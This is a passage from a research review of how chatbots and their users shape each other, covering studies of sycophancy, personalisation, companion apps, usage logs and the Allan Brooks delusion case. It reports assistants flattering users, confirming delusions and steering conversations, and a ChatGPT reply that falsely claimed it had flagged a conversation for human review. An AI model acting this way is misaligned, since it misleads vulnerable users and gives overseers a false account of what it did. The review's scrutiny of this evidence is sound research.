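A drift of 2 points is small compared with a typical error of 15, and the biased program did not make people measurably less accurate overall. The drift could matter more when a company pools what it learns from millions of users, because averaging mostly cancels their random errors but does not remove a drift they all share.

People also thought that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equally large effects. Someone who can't tell that a program has biased them is unlikely to correct for it when they next supply data.

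Another experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced white men 85 percent of the time when asked for photographs of a financial manager. Participants had to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces. They chose the white man 32.4 percent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2 percent afterwards. In a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. Each viewing lasted 1.5 seconds, so the pictures influenced people without a conversation or an argument. The experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted beyond the session.

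### Flattering advice about a conflict

An assistant has more room to flatter people when advising them about their own lives than when the subject is a row of faces. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI-written reply that sided with either the writer or the readers. In the third, 800 people chatted for eight rounds with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own past.

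Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how the sycophantic group's ratings differed from the other group's on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style (804 people) | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
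| Imagined dispute, labelled as AI or human (801 people) | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own conflicts. Even these effects were large for a single conversation.

It is harder to tell how much of the difference flattery caused, because neither version of the model in the live experiment was neutral. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants gave their ratings only after the chat, so flattery may have made them more sure they were right, criticism may have made them less sure, or both. The flattering version was more realistic, because it endorsed people's actions about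 as often as leading commercial models do, and few people use an assistant that always condemns them.

The live conflicts were also ambiguous by design, and some participants were presumably right, so becoming more certain of it would not be a mistake for them. The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery worsens judgement, because in those a crowd of readers had at least judged the writer to be wrong. None of the experiments recorded whether anyone later apologised.

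Unlike in the face experiment, labeling the reply as written by a person or by an AI made no significant difference to how strongly it affected people. A warm, chatty style didn't change the results either. But people who saw the source as more objective became more convinced that they were right and less willing to reconcile. A warning that a reply comes from an AI may therefore do little good if people think of AI as impartial.

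### Why the preference for flattery matters

The preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that after the live chats, people who had used the flattering version rated its replies 0.46 points (9 percent) higher for quality than people who had used the other version rated theirs. They also trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions, by 0.61 points (13 percent). These are differences in ratings on a seven-point scale, so the 13 percent doesn't mean 13 percent more visits.

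In the experiment, the same eight rounds of chat both changed what people believed and produced the kind of approval that can make an assistant's next version more flattering. Cheng and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop.

The experiment can't show whether flattery made people want more flattery or whether they already liked it, because nobody had a second conversation. It also didn't test whether people who got criticism would have stopped using the assistant.

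A model in training usually produces several plausible replies to the same message, and few of them would call the user's behaviour morally unacceptable. Flattery would have a smaller advantage over a tactful correction than over such a condemnation, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much smaller.

### Agreement when the code still fails

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested sycophancy on a problem with a checkable answer. Twenty-four undergraduates who were fairly new to machine learning tried to repair two programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, in random order, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. A separate model, which could see the solutions, identified any misconception in the student's message and passed it to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot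 was told to go along with the misconception, while the other was not and usually corrected it.

With the corrective chatbot, students closed 49 percent of the gap between the faulty program's score and the repaired program's. With the sycophantic one, they closed 5 percent, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. The difference between the chatbots was statistically clear, even though there were only 24 students and their results varied enormously.

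The students behaved similarly with both chatbots, putting about as many misconceptions into their questions and relying on the advice about as often. But they spent 47 percent of their time following unhelpful advice with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3 percent with the other one. One student asked about a problem that the program didn't have, received code to fix it, and spent several more rounds trying to get that code to run.

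A company would probably gain less than these numbers suggest by removing sycophancy from an ordinary assistant. The corrective chatbot had help from a model that had the answers, and most assistants don't have that help. The results also depended on how students phrased their requests. In pilot tests, both chatbots gave similar answers to open requests such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", because these gave the sycophantic one no opinion to agree with. The researchers therefore encouraged students to start from their own hypotheses. Frequent chatbot users seemed to suffer less from the sycophantic version, possibly because they had learned to ask differently, but the researchers didn't control how often students used chatbots, so other differences between students could explain this.

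Before and after each task, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The corrective chatbot made them more confident in correct answers overall, mainly by weakening wrong beliefs, while the sycophantic one had no clear effect. But the number of statements they got right did not differ significantly between the chatbots.

The quiz came minutes after the chat, so it is weak evidence about skill. A student may remember that this program needed its data rescaled but fail to recognise the same fault in another program a month later. To test for a lasting change in skill, researchers would need to give people new problems after a delay and without the assistant.

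Only 7 of the 24 students described a difference related to sycophancy. Some noticed that one session had gone worse and blamed themselves. One thought they had asked irrelevant questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any. This was an attribution error because, although their questions had contributed, the other chatbot responded to the same sort of question with a correction.

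The students rated the sycophantic and corrective chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, whereas people in the conflict experiment had preferred the sycophantic one. The students also thought the corrective chatbot had offered more alternative ideas and that their program had improved more with it. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest preference either way. Still, the difference between the two experiments makes sense, because the students could see when their program's score hadn't changed.

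### What five days of personalisation changed

Short experiments can't show whether an effect builds up. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. In one group, the assistant had no record of earlier days' conversations. In a second, the software summarised all earlier conversations each night and put the summary into the model's instructions for the following day. In a third, the instructions contained a fixed profile based on a questionnaire the participant had filled in before the study. The model's weights did not change in any group.

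Many of the changes over the week occurred with or without personalisation. With each session, people felt closer to the assistant (by 0.15 points) and found it more competent and more useful (by 0.14 points each). They also described their conversations as deeper and more intimate. By the end, people in all three groups were more likely to find it acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot or tell it intimate things. Personalisation had no significant effect on how close people felt, and the trial was large enough that it would probably have detected a moderate effect.

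Everybody in the trial talked to a chatbot every day, so the rise in attachment over the week is a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized one. It therefore doesn't establish that repeated use causes attachment regardless of what the assistant knows about its user. The rise could also have come from the daily changes of topic or from participants getting used to the routine. A fourth group that wrote a diary for a week would have helped to separate these explanations.

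Personalisation did change a few things, some unexpectedly. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the assistant's advice than the group without personalisation, by 0.34 to 0.39 points. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike an assistant that seems to know them too soon. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the memory group's assistant had nothing to remember. But its instructions, unlike those of the unpersonalised assistant, told it how to personalise, and the researchers point out that this wording may have affected its advice. Willingness to follow advice then rose in all groups, fastest in the questionnaire group.

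At the end of the week, both personalised groups were also slightly less likely than the group without personalisation to find it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots. The questionnaire group was more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the group without personalisation. The researchers guess, but did not test, that a model working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine and is a poorer substitute for a person.

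The most interesting result for the feedback loop is that people's disclosure grew faster when the assistant had memory. The researchers counted the pieces of personal information in each participant's messages, and the count rose by about 0.25 per session with memory, compared with about 0.16 without personalisation. In the memory group, what a person said on Monday changed the assistant on Tuesday, which could lead the person to say more, giving the assistant more to work with on Wednesday. The trial compared an assistant with this loop through context to an otherwise similar one that forgot everything.

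The evidence for it is thin, however. The analysis was exploratory, with no correction for the number of outcomes tested, and the groups' averages over the whole week (3.34 and 3.04) were not significantly different. A simpler explanation is that an assistant that remembers yesterday's argument with a sister can ask how it turned out, and the answer counts as a disclosure even if the person has become no more open. The memory group didn't report deeper conversations than the others, which could mean that people shared more without noticing or that the extra details were trivial.

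Memory did not make people more gullible in a final test, where they judged an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. The memory group accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation. It may have accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but that is not a sign of gullibility.

Two other trials that Akbulut and colleagues cite suggest that effects on intentions can carry over into people's lives. In one, by Luettgau and others, people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice about health, careers and relationships. The other, by a team that included two researchers from the conflict experiments, found that repeated exposure to sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with human interaction.

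People also bring expectations from one chatbot to the next. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but by the third week their impressions of the two had begun to converge. If experience with one assistant shapes how people react to another, a company that trains on its users' reactions may partly be training on the effects of a competitor's product. But the participants had chosen their own companions, and some may see all chatbots in much the same way.

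### Three weeks with a companion

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included the kind of comparison group that the personalisation trial lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 people who finished took part more than six days a week on average.

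Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, on social health (a scale covering friendships, family and a sense of belonging) or on how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. This is evidence against large effects, but the trial could easily have missed small ones, because with about 78 people in each group it had a good chance of detecting only differences of around 0.45 standard deviations or more.

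The Replika group did report a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than the word-game group after one week and again after two, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The gap was gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe it as a rise in the desire to connect with other people, but the questions weren't limited to human company. The gap could equally mean that Replika left people wanting more of something, or that word games were a satisfying distraction.

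The researchers put more weight on the finding that people who attributed more humanlike qualities to Replika, such as feelings or consciousness, also reported that it had affected their social lives more, usually for the better. Random assignment can't show whether seeing Replika as humanlike caused this difference, because participants weren't assigned to see it that way. The same pattern appeared more weakly among the word-game players, some of whom attributed humanlike qualities to the games. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect how people answer questionnaires.

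Guingrich and Graziano used an unmodified version of Replika and did not separate the effect of a companion that adapts to its user from that of one that doesn't. Their result includes any influence that three weeks of chat had on the app itself, but they can't say how large that influence was.

This was the only main experiment here that checked on people four weeks later. Sixty-five people in each group replied. In the Replika group, 22 percent of them had kept using the app after the trial, while 62 percent of those in the word-game group had kept playing. The companion was less habit-forming than the word games for these participants, but most of them had not gone looking for a companion. People who seek out companion apps often mention loneliness or a wish for connection, and they are the ones who keep using the apps, talk for hours and produce most of the conversations that a company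 could learn from.

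## Records of real use: whether users adapt and who steers

The main experiments on people lasted three weeks at most. Logs of ordinary use can span years and more than a million conversations, so they can reveal slower changes. But they are better at showing that something changed than why.

### Whether practice changes people

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot to test whether users keep learning, gradually writing better requests and handing over harder tasks. They chose 11,905 people who had not used Copilot in the first three months of 2024, and so were probably new, and followed all their conversations from April to September.

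Between the first and last quarters of each person's active days, average sentence length, the measure of message complexity, rose by 6 to 10 percent. The share of conversations that ended with the user's task completed rose by 0 to 2 percent. The corresponding changes across all Copilot users were about three times larger, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger.

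Heavy users, who were active on at least 26 days, wrote longer sentences than light users, sent more messages per conversation and more often wanted help with programming or writing. They already behaved differently early on, so these differences mostly reflect what kind of people became heavy users rather than the effects of practice.

Copilot users did change in one respect, as the number of different tasks and subjects they brought to it fell by roughly 10 to 30 percent between the first and last quarters of their use. They seem to have tried several things and then kept to a few, which is a kind of adaptation but not continual improvement.

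These measures are crude. A language model judged whether each task was complete, and when Hicke and Tomlinson checked 300 conversations from another dataset by hand, they agreed with each other on only 62 percent. Many of the chats the model labelled incomplete had no task, such as those where the user typed only "Hi", so the researchers treat completion as a sign of how concrete the request was. Averages can also hide change. If half the users start writing longer sentences and half start writing shorter ones, the average stays the same.

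The study also didn't measure trust, belief or skill. If Nadia worded her requests the same way all year but checked her drafts less and less, a log of her messages would show only that her wording stayed the same.

### How newcomers can make a population seem to learn

Copilot's users as a group seemed to be learning. Between the first and last ten days of the study, simple factual questions fell from 62.4 to 49.2 percent of conversations, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1 to 11.6 percent.

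A group can change like this even if each member changes little. Suppose that in April 1,000 people write sentences that average 10 words. By September, practice has raised their average to 10.8, an increase of 8 percent. Another 1,000 people have joined, and their sentences have averaged 14 words since their first day. The average for everyone is now 12.4 words, an increase of 24 percent, mostly because of the newcomers.

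Hicke and Tomlinson checked for this by looking at people who were active on only one to four days and so had little time to learn. Those who arrived later in the study already behaved like the later population, so they had brought different habits with them.

If a company retrains on each month's chats, its model will learn from steadily more complex requests even if no existing user changes. Users would then be influencing the assistant without it influencing them, unless improvements in the assistant attracted the new users, which would make it a sampling loop. The Copilot records don't show why the new users came.

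### Habits that form in a few conversations

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) separated how people word a request from what they ask for. In "Please write a Python program", "Please" is the wording and the program is the task. They studied the opening messages of 139,535 conversations by 7,955 users of WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. They used software to convert each piece of text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and counted a wording or task as new if its list differed enough from the lists for everything the user had written before.

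Among the 2,032 most committed users, the average number of different tasks and wordings after *i* conversations closely followed these two formulas:

tasks ≈ 0.645*i* + 0.898

wordings ≈ 1.004 × ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

That gives about four tasks and two wordings after five conversations, and about fourteen tasks but only three or four wordings after twenty. People kept asking for new things but mostly worded their requests in the same few ways.

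The users didn't all settle on the same wording, though. On a scale where identical texts are 0 apart, different users' wording stayed about 0.156 apart, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 for one user's consecutive conversations. So there was no sign that experience leads everyone to one best way of writing a request, or that the assistant was making everyone's requests sound alike.

Early wording also predicted later wording. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29 percent of later ones, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as priming, meaning that the first few conversations shape the rest, but these users may already have been polite. The researchers tried to rule this out by adding a term for each user's general tendency to use a word. But whether someone wrote "please" in their first five conversations is also a fixed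 fact about that person, so the analysis can't separate an effect of those conversations from an existing habit. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't settle causal claims.

A new model seemed to disrupt these habits. The WildChat site offered GPT-3.5 and later added GPT-4, and 246 people had more than three conversations with each. Their last few requests to GPT-3.5 were worded very much alike, but their first few requests to GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a new user's early requests differ from one another. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the switch led users to start exploring again.

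The measurement supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because it compares people's GPT-4 requests with their GPT-3.5 requests and does not compare the GPT-4 requests with one another. Someone who replaced one fixed wording with another would score the same as someone who tried five. People may also have used GPT-4 for different tasks, and the study found that wording varies with the type of task, most of all when people want emotional support. Still, a new version apparently can change how established users write. If they are also experimenting, a company that retrains on the first few weeks of reactions will be learning from people who haven't yet settled on a way of writing requests.

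### Who is in WildChat

Companies rarely publish their users' chats, so researchers rely heavily on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose largest version contains about 4.7 million. They use it to study people and to train models, as in the self-distillation experiment. WildChat's creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software, if they agreed to have their conversations published.

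An offer like that doesn't attract typical users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that even light WildChat users devoted 14.5 percent of their conversations to programming and 21.6 percent to creative writing, compared with 5.1 and 3.5 percent for light Copilot users. WildChat's overall mix of tasks and subjects was most like that of the heaviest Copilot users.

In the largest version of the dataset, 39 percent of the entries begin with the same 500 characters as at least a hundred others, which suggests that they were sent by programs rather than by people having conversations. About 200,000 entries use a template that describes the model as an AI called Zexy in a video game's group chat. The sender was presumably using the site as a free service for their own product. Most of the largest surges in such entries came after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left the later data out of their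 main analysis.

Individuals are also hard to follow. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so one person may appear as several users, and a whole office may appear as one. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 95 percent of WildChat's users have a single conversation. It adds that people who know their chats will be published may write differently.

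These problems affect the evidence on habits too, because a program that sends the same template every day looks like a person with a very firm habit. But Zhu and colleagues used data from before the largest surges, and the Copilot study, which had removed likely bots and identified people more reliably, also found that users changed little. So the finding that habits are stable is fairly secure, but the exact number of conversations it takes to form them is less certain.

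### Did messages become less diverse after model updates?

Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model predicts lock-in when trust is high enough, and they looked for early signs of it in WildChat. They reasoned that if a feedback loop were reinforcing some ideas at the expense of others, users' messages would become less diverse, and that the decline would speed up whenever OpenAI released a version trained on newer human data.

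They had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "meditation". Software then arranged more than five million of these in a tree, with broad subjects near the root and specific ideas at the tips. Their main analysis used only the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

To score diversity, they took pairs of concepts at random and found the smallest branch that contained both. With *T* for the size of the whole tree and *B* for the size of that branch, the score is

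diversity = 1 − log(average of *T*/*B*) / log *T*

Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If the smallest branch containing each pair is the whole tree, *T*/*B* is 1 and the score is 1. If the smallest branch containing each pair has a thousand concepts, *T*/*B* is 1,000 and the score is 0.5.

They then used regression kink design, which fits one curve to the scores before the site switched to a new version and another to the scores afterwards, and tests whether the slope changes abruptly at the switch. Most other influences, such as the growing popularity of chatbots, should change gradually and so wouldn't cause a sudden bend. WildChat had enough data to test three updates, two to GPT-3.5 and one to GPT-4. On the main measure, the slope turned downward at all three.

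Diversity can bend downward while still rising, if it rises more slowly than before. Over the whole year, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. After the second GPT-3.5 update, one alternative measure showed an upward change that was not quite statistically significant. Diversity tended to fall with greater use among the heaviest users and to rise with greater use among lighter ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may be discovering more uses for the models, and that light users who get little out of them may leave.

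They describe WildChat as free of self-selection bias, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to Copilot. Their result still has value, because a constant over-representation of programmers and novelists would not by itself cause a trend in the data to change on the day of an update. The 39 percent figure for templates also doesn't apply to their data, because they used an earlier version of WildChat that covers about a year, and they removed nearly 98,000 conversations with repeated openings.

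A more serious problem is that a new version may suddenly attract different people to the site or lead existing users to try different tasks. Qiu and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing 181 very active users with themselves over time, controlling for language, date and other factors. Each update was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (*p* = 0.07).

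WildChat's bias is a bigger problem for the claim that a loop caused the change. OpenAI may not have trained on these particular conversations. Qiu and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter as long as WildChat resembles the use of GPT models in general, but the comparison with Copilot suggests that it probably doesn't resemble typical use. A new version may also differ from the old one in many ways unrelated to users' beliefs. The scores measure what people wrote about, not what they believed. Someone who spends a month asking careful questions about one religious dispute will score as less diverse but may become more open-minded. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the declines occurred.

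The evidence that assistants have made people's vocabulary more alike is better. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched 824,634 podcast episodes of mostly unscripted speech for words that ChatGPT used unusually often. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more episodes 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release than expected from words with a similar earlier history. Its use then dropped to about 15 percent below the expected level, around the time that people came to recognise it as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI made GPT-4o free. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common. The researchers also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used particular words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When people described new pictures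 aloud a few minutes later, they used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. So chatbots do influence the words people use, but the influence can fade or even reverse once people notice it. The study doesn't show whether the changed speech then affected later models, which would complete the feedback loop.

### Who prompts the next turn

People in the European Union have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people in the United States and Europe to request and donate their ChatGPT histories. Each participant had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The donations contain about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. Participants wrote most of their messages before hearing of the study, so they were less likely than WildChat's users to have been writing for an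 audience.

The researchers used GPT-4o to label signs of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that isn't human. It flagged 22.5 percent of participants' messages and 47.1 percent of ChatGPT's. The definitions were loose. A participant's message counted if it contained "you", "please" or "lol", and 72 percent of those flagged contained "you" or a similar pronoun. "Can you shorten this?" would count, though few people who type it think they are talking to a person. For ChatGPT, the signs included saying "I" and expressing feelings, as in "I am glad".

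The change over time is more informative than the totals because the definitions stayed the same. Participants' rate stayed between 20 and 30 percent, while ChatGPT's rose from about 30 percent in mid-2024 to about 60 percent by the end. The conversations became more human-like because OpenAI's product changed. People kept writing much as before, which fits the other evidence of stable habits.

To study steering, Karnam and colleagues looked at how ChatGPT ended its replies. In 57.1 percent of exchanges, it made no suggestion and asked no question. Participants took up its suggestion or question in 18.3 percent of exchanges and didn't in the other 24.6 percent. They therefore went along with about 43 percent of the suggestions and questions they received.

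After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of conversations in which the participant followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent. ChatGPT was also making more suggestions, and longer conversations offer more chances to follow one, so people didn't necessarily become four times as compliant. If someone has a 10 percent chance of following a suggestion in each exchange, the chance of doing so at least once is 19 percent over two exchanges and 47 percent over six. Conversations in which people followed suggestions did get longer after the release, but the length could be a cause of their doing so as well as a result.

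"Steering" also covers some ordinary help. If ChatGPT asks Nadia when her grant application is due and she answers, this counts as successful steering, although she chose the task. It also counts if ChatGPT offers to write a press release she hadn't thought of and she says yes, though only this second exchange changes what she does next. A company that treats longer conversations as a sign of satisfaction has a similar problem, because a chat that continues at the assistant's suggestion can produce much the same data as one that continues because the user wanted more.

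The share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month also rose, from around 40 percent in May 2024 to nearly 70 percent by mid-2025. Companion exchanges remained a small part of the average participant's use, rising from 5.7 to 9.1 percent of exchanges, and a large share of these companion exchanges were role-play. Over the same period, participants discussed a wider range of topics and disclosed more kinds of personal information.

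This widening seems to contradict the Copilot study, in which people narrowed their use. Both findings can be right, because ChatGPT gained voice conversation and other features over nearly three years, whereas the Copilot records cover six months of 2024. But newcomers could also explain some of the change in ChatGPT use. Karnam and colleagues report averages for whoever was active each month, and many participants joined partway through. Unlike the Copilot study, theirs didn't separate changes in existing users from differences between people who joined early and late. The sample also left out anyone who had tried ChatGPT and soon given up.

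### Approval of conversations that may disempower

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more serious kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Disempowerment is seldom visible in a single transcript, so they measured the potential for it. For example, an assistant that confirms a delusion has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

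Anthropic's models rated each conversation. Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common of the three severe types, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

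Many of the conversations that could distort someone's view of reality followed a feedback loop in which the user asked for confirmation, the assistant gave it, and the user built a further claim on it. Most of these conversations escalated. Conversations in which people asked for moral verdicts or for words to send to someone were usually steadier, with the same kind of request and answer repeated.

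In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held for all three types. The share was below average when users showed signs, often regret, of having acted against their own values or judgement. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

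That is a problem if a company trains on the ratings. Nadia might give a thumbs-up to an angry message the assistant wrote for her, send it to a trustee and regret it the next day. She would have little reason to change the rating, and training on it would make such messages more likely. The low overall rate offers limited protection, because a model can learn to treat a small minority of users differently, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

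However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't prove that people preferred the harmful part. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask for reassurance may just rate more generously than people whose code won't run.

Users' ratings don't necessarily carry over directly into a model's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training, on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering answers. They generated up to 32 replies to each and let the preference model choose the best. Choosing from more replies didn't substantially change the rate of disempowering answers, so this preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, neither favoured such answers, as users' ratings did, nor selected against them.

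The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June. However, the increase took several months, and a change caused only by the new models should have appeared at once. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase either, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects.

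The trend may not reflect ordinary use, because it comes entirely from conversations that people chose to rate. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 with disempowering potential and 400 complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, 800 rated conversations remain, and the share with disempowering potential rises from 5 to 6.25 percent even though there are still only 50. More vulnerable people may also have started leaving ratings, or the same people may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

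Only that last possibility would be user adaptation, and the study can't isolate it because it didn't link conversations by the same person. Anthropic could test it by following consenting users across several releases, as the Copilot study followed its users for six months.

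## Delusional conversations and the question of responsibility

For about three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, believed that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the world's encryption. He kept the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, and let Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyse them. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT built up Brooks's belief that the fate of the world depended on him. Few cases of chatbot harm are so fully documented, so this one is a good test of how much can be learned about causes from a record of the conversation.

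### What the Brooks transcripts show

Brooks had used ChatGPT for about two years, mostly for emails, recipes and work. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), he asked it about pi on 6 May and remarked that mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT praised the remark. Brooks then wondered whether numbers might change over time, and 36 messages after his first question, ChatGPT told him that he had "pierced the veil".

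Brooks and ChatGPT both kept adding to the theory. Brooks supplied the idea of numbers that change. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics", suggested trying it on a classic packing puzzle and said it was worth patenting. When Brooks asked where else it might apply, ChatGPT proposed cryptography, and it soon claimed that the two of them had cracked modern codes. It urged him to warn government agencies. When the agencies didn't reply, ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him, and he began looking through the curtains before going outside.

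He repeatedly doubted all this. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), his lawyers count more than 50 requests for a reality check. But he was asking ChatGPT, the source he doubted, and it reassured him each time. When his brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT argued that his brother was mistaken. The enthusiasm of four friends who saw screenshots also encouraged him.

Brooks consulted a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, twice. The first time, Gemini answered that if the theory were viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein. On 24 May, he realised that his earlier questions had been leading, opened a new chat and described the discovery as a hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Brooks spent half an hour passing messages between the two chatbots, and by the end he no longer believed in the theory. The complaint's account of his recovery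 mentions only the second set of answers, but the first suggests that his wording could draw a similar response from another company's product.

The transcripts show that ChatGPT did more than repeat Brooks's ideas. It brought in cryptography, which made the theory frightening. Adler ran automated classifiers on one conversation of more than 200 messages, using tools that Futurism says OpenAI had developed for research with MIT. Milton reports that 86 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement and 91 percent flattered Brooks as unique. These figures don't measure the replies' effect on Brooks, which would require knowing what he would have believed after different replies.

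When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it wrote that it had reinforced a narrative and that "it became a feedback loop". His lawyers quote this as an acknowledgement of manipulation, but it is poor evidence, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is another generated reply. ChatGPT was agreeing with an angry user as readily as it had agreed with an excited one. It also told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. *Speaking to No One* (Brosnahan and Lipińska, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which a chatbot gets a calculation wrong and explains that it had been lazy and had confused the answer with another one in its "cache".

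The complaint contrasts the ChatGPT that Brooks used safely from 2023 with the version he used in May 2025. OpenAI had withdrawn its most flattering GPT-4o update about a week before he asked about pi, so that update probably wasn't the direct cause. The previous version of GPT-4o was back in use, along with a memory feature that OpenAI had expanded in April. But Brooks was also asking about a different subject, so comparing his experiences before and after can't show whether the product or the subject made the difference.

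### Would it have happened anyway?

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that cases like this arise from "bidirectional belief amplification". A user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, the user becomes more convinced and says so, and the stronger statement becomes part of the text that shapes the chatbot's next reply. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Two of the researchers say they have seen similar patterns in British mental health clinics, in people with emerging psychosis or mania.

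The researchers tested the idea on 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a worker whose colleagues had not invited them to lunch, and the researchers set how paranoid the worker was. Another copy played the chatbot in one of six styles, which ranged from encouraging paranoia to asking questions. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

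Paranoia in one side's messages predicted paranoia in the other's next message, even after the researchers controlled for how paranoid each side had already been. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. Multiplying them gives a loop gain of about 0.17, meaning that an increase in paranoia would return to the side where it began at about 17% of its original size, and would die out if only the exchange sustained it. It could still grow if paranoia also carried over from each side's own earlier messages, or if the chatbot had instructions to encourage it.

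The main weakness is that the same model played both sides. When the simulated worker became more suspicious, GPT-4o-mini was following the conversation so far, as it also did when playing the chatbot. In effect, the experiment measured *c*, the assistant's tendency to follow its input, twice, but not *b*. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking. They present the result as evidence of how GPT-4o-mini adapts to paranoia and as groundwork for studies with people.

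The rival account is that the person would have become delusional anyway and the chatbot only supplied the subject matter. Delusions have often been about technology. Milton mentions psychiatric patients in Vienna in the 1910s who believed that projectors and X-rays controlled them, and nobody thinks the projectors made them ill. Someone who becomes manic today may well spend the night talking to a chatbot, and the log will be full of agreement whether or not that agreement affected the illness.

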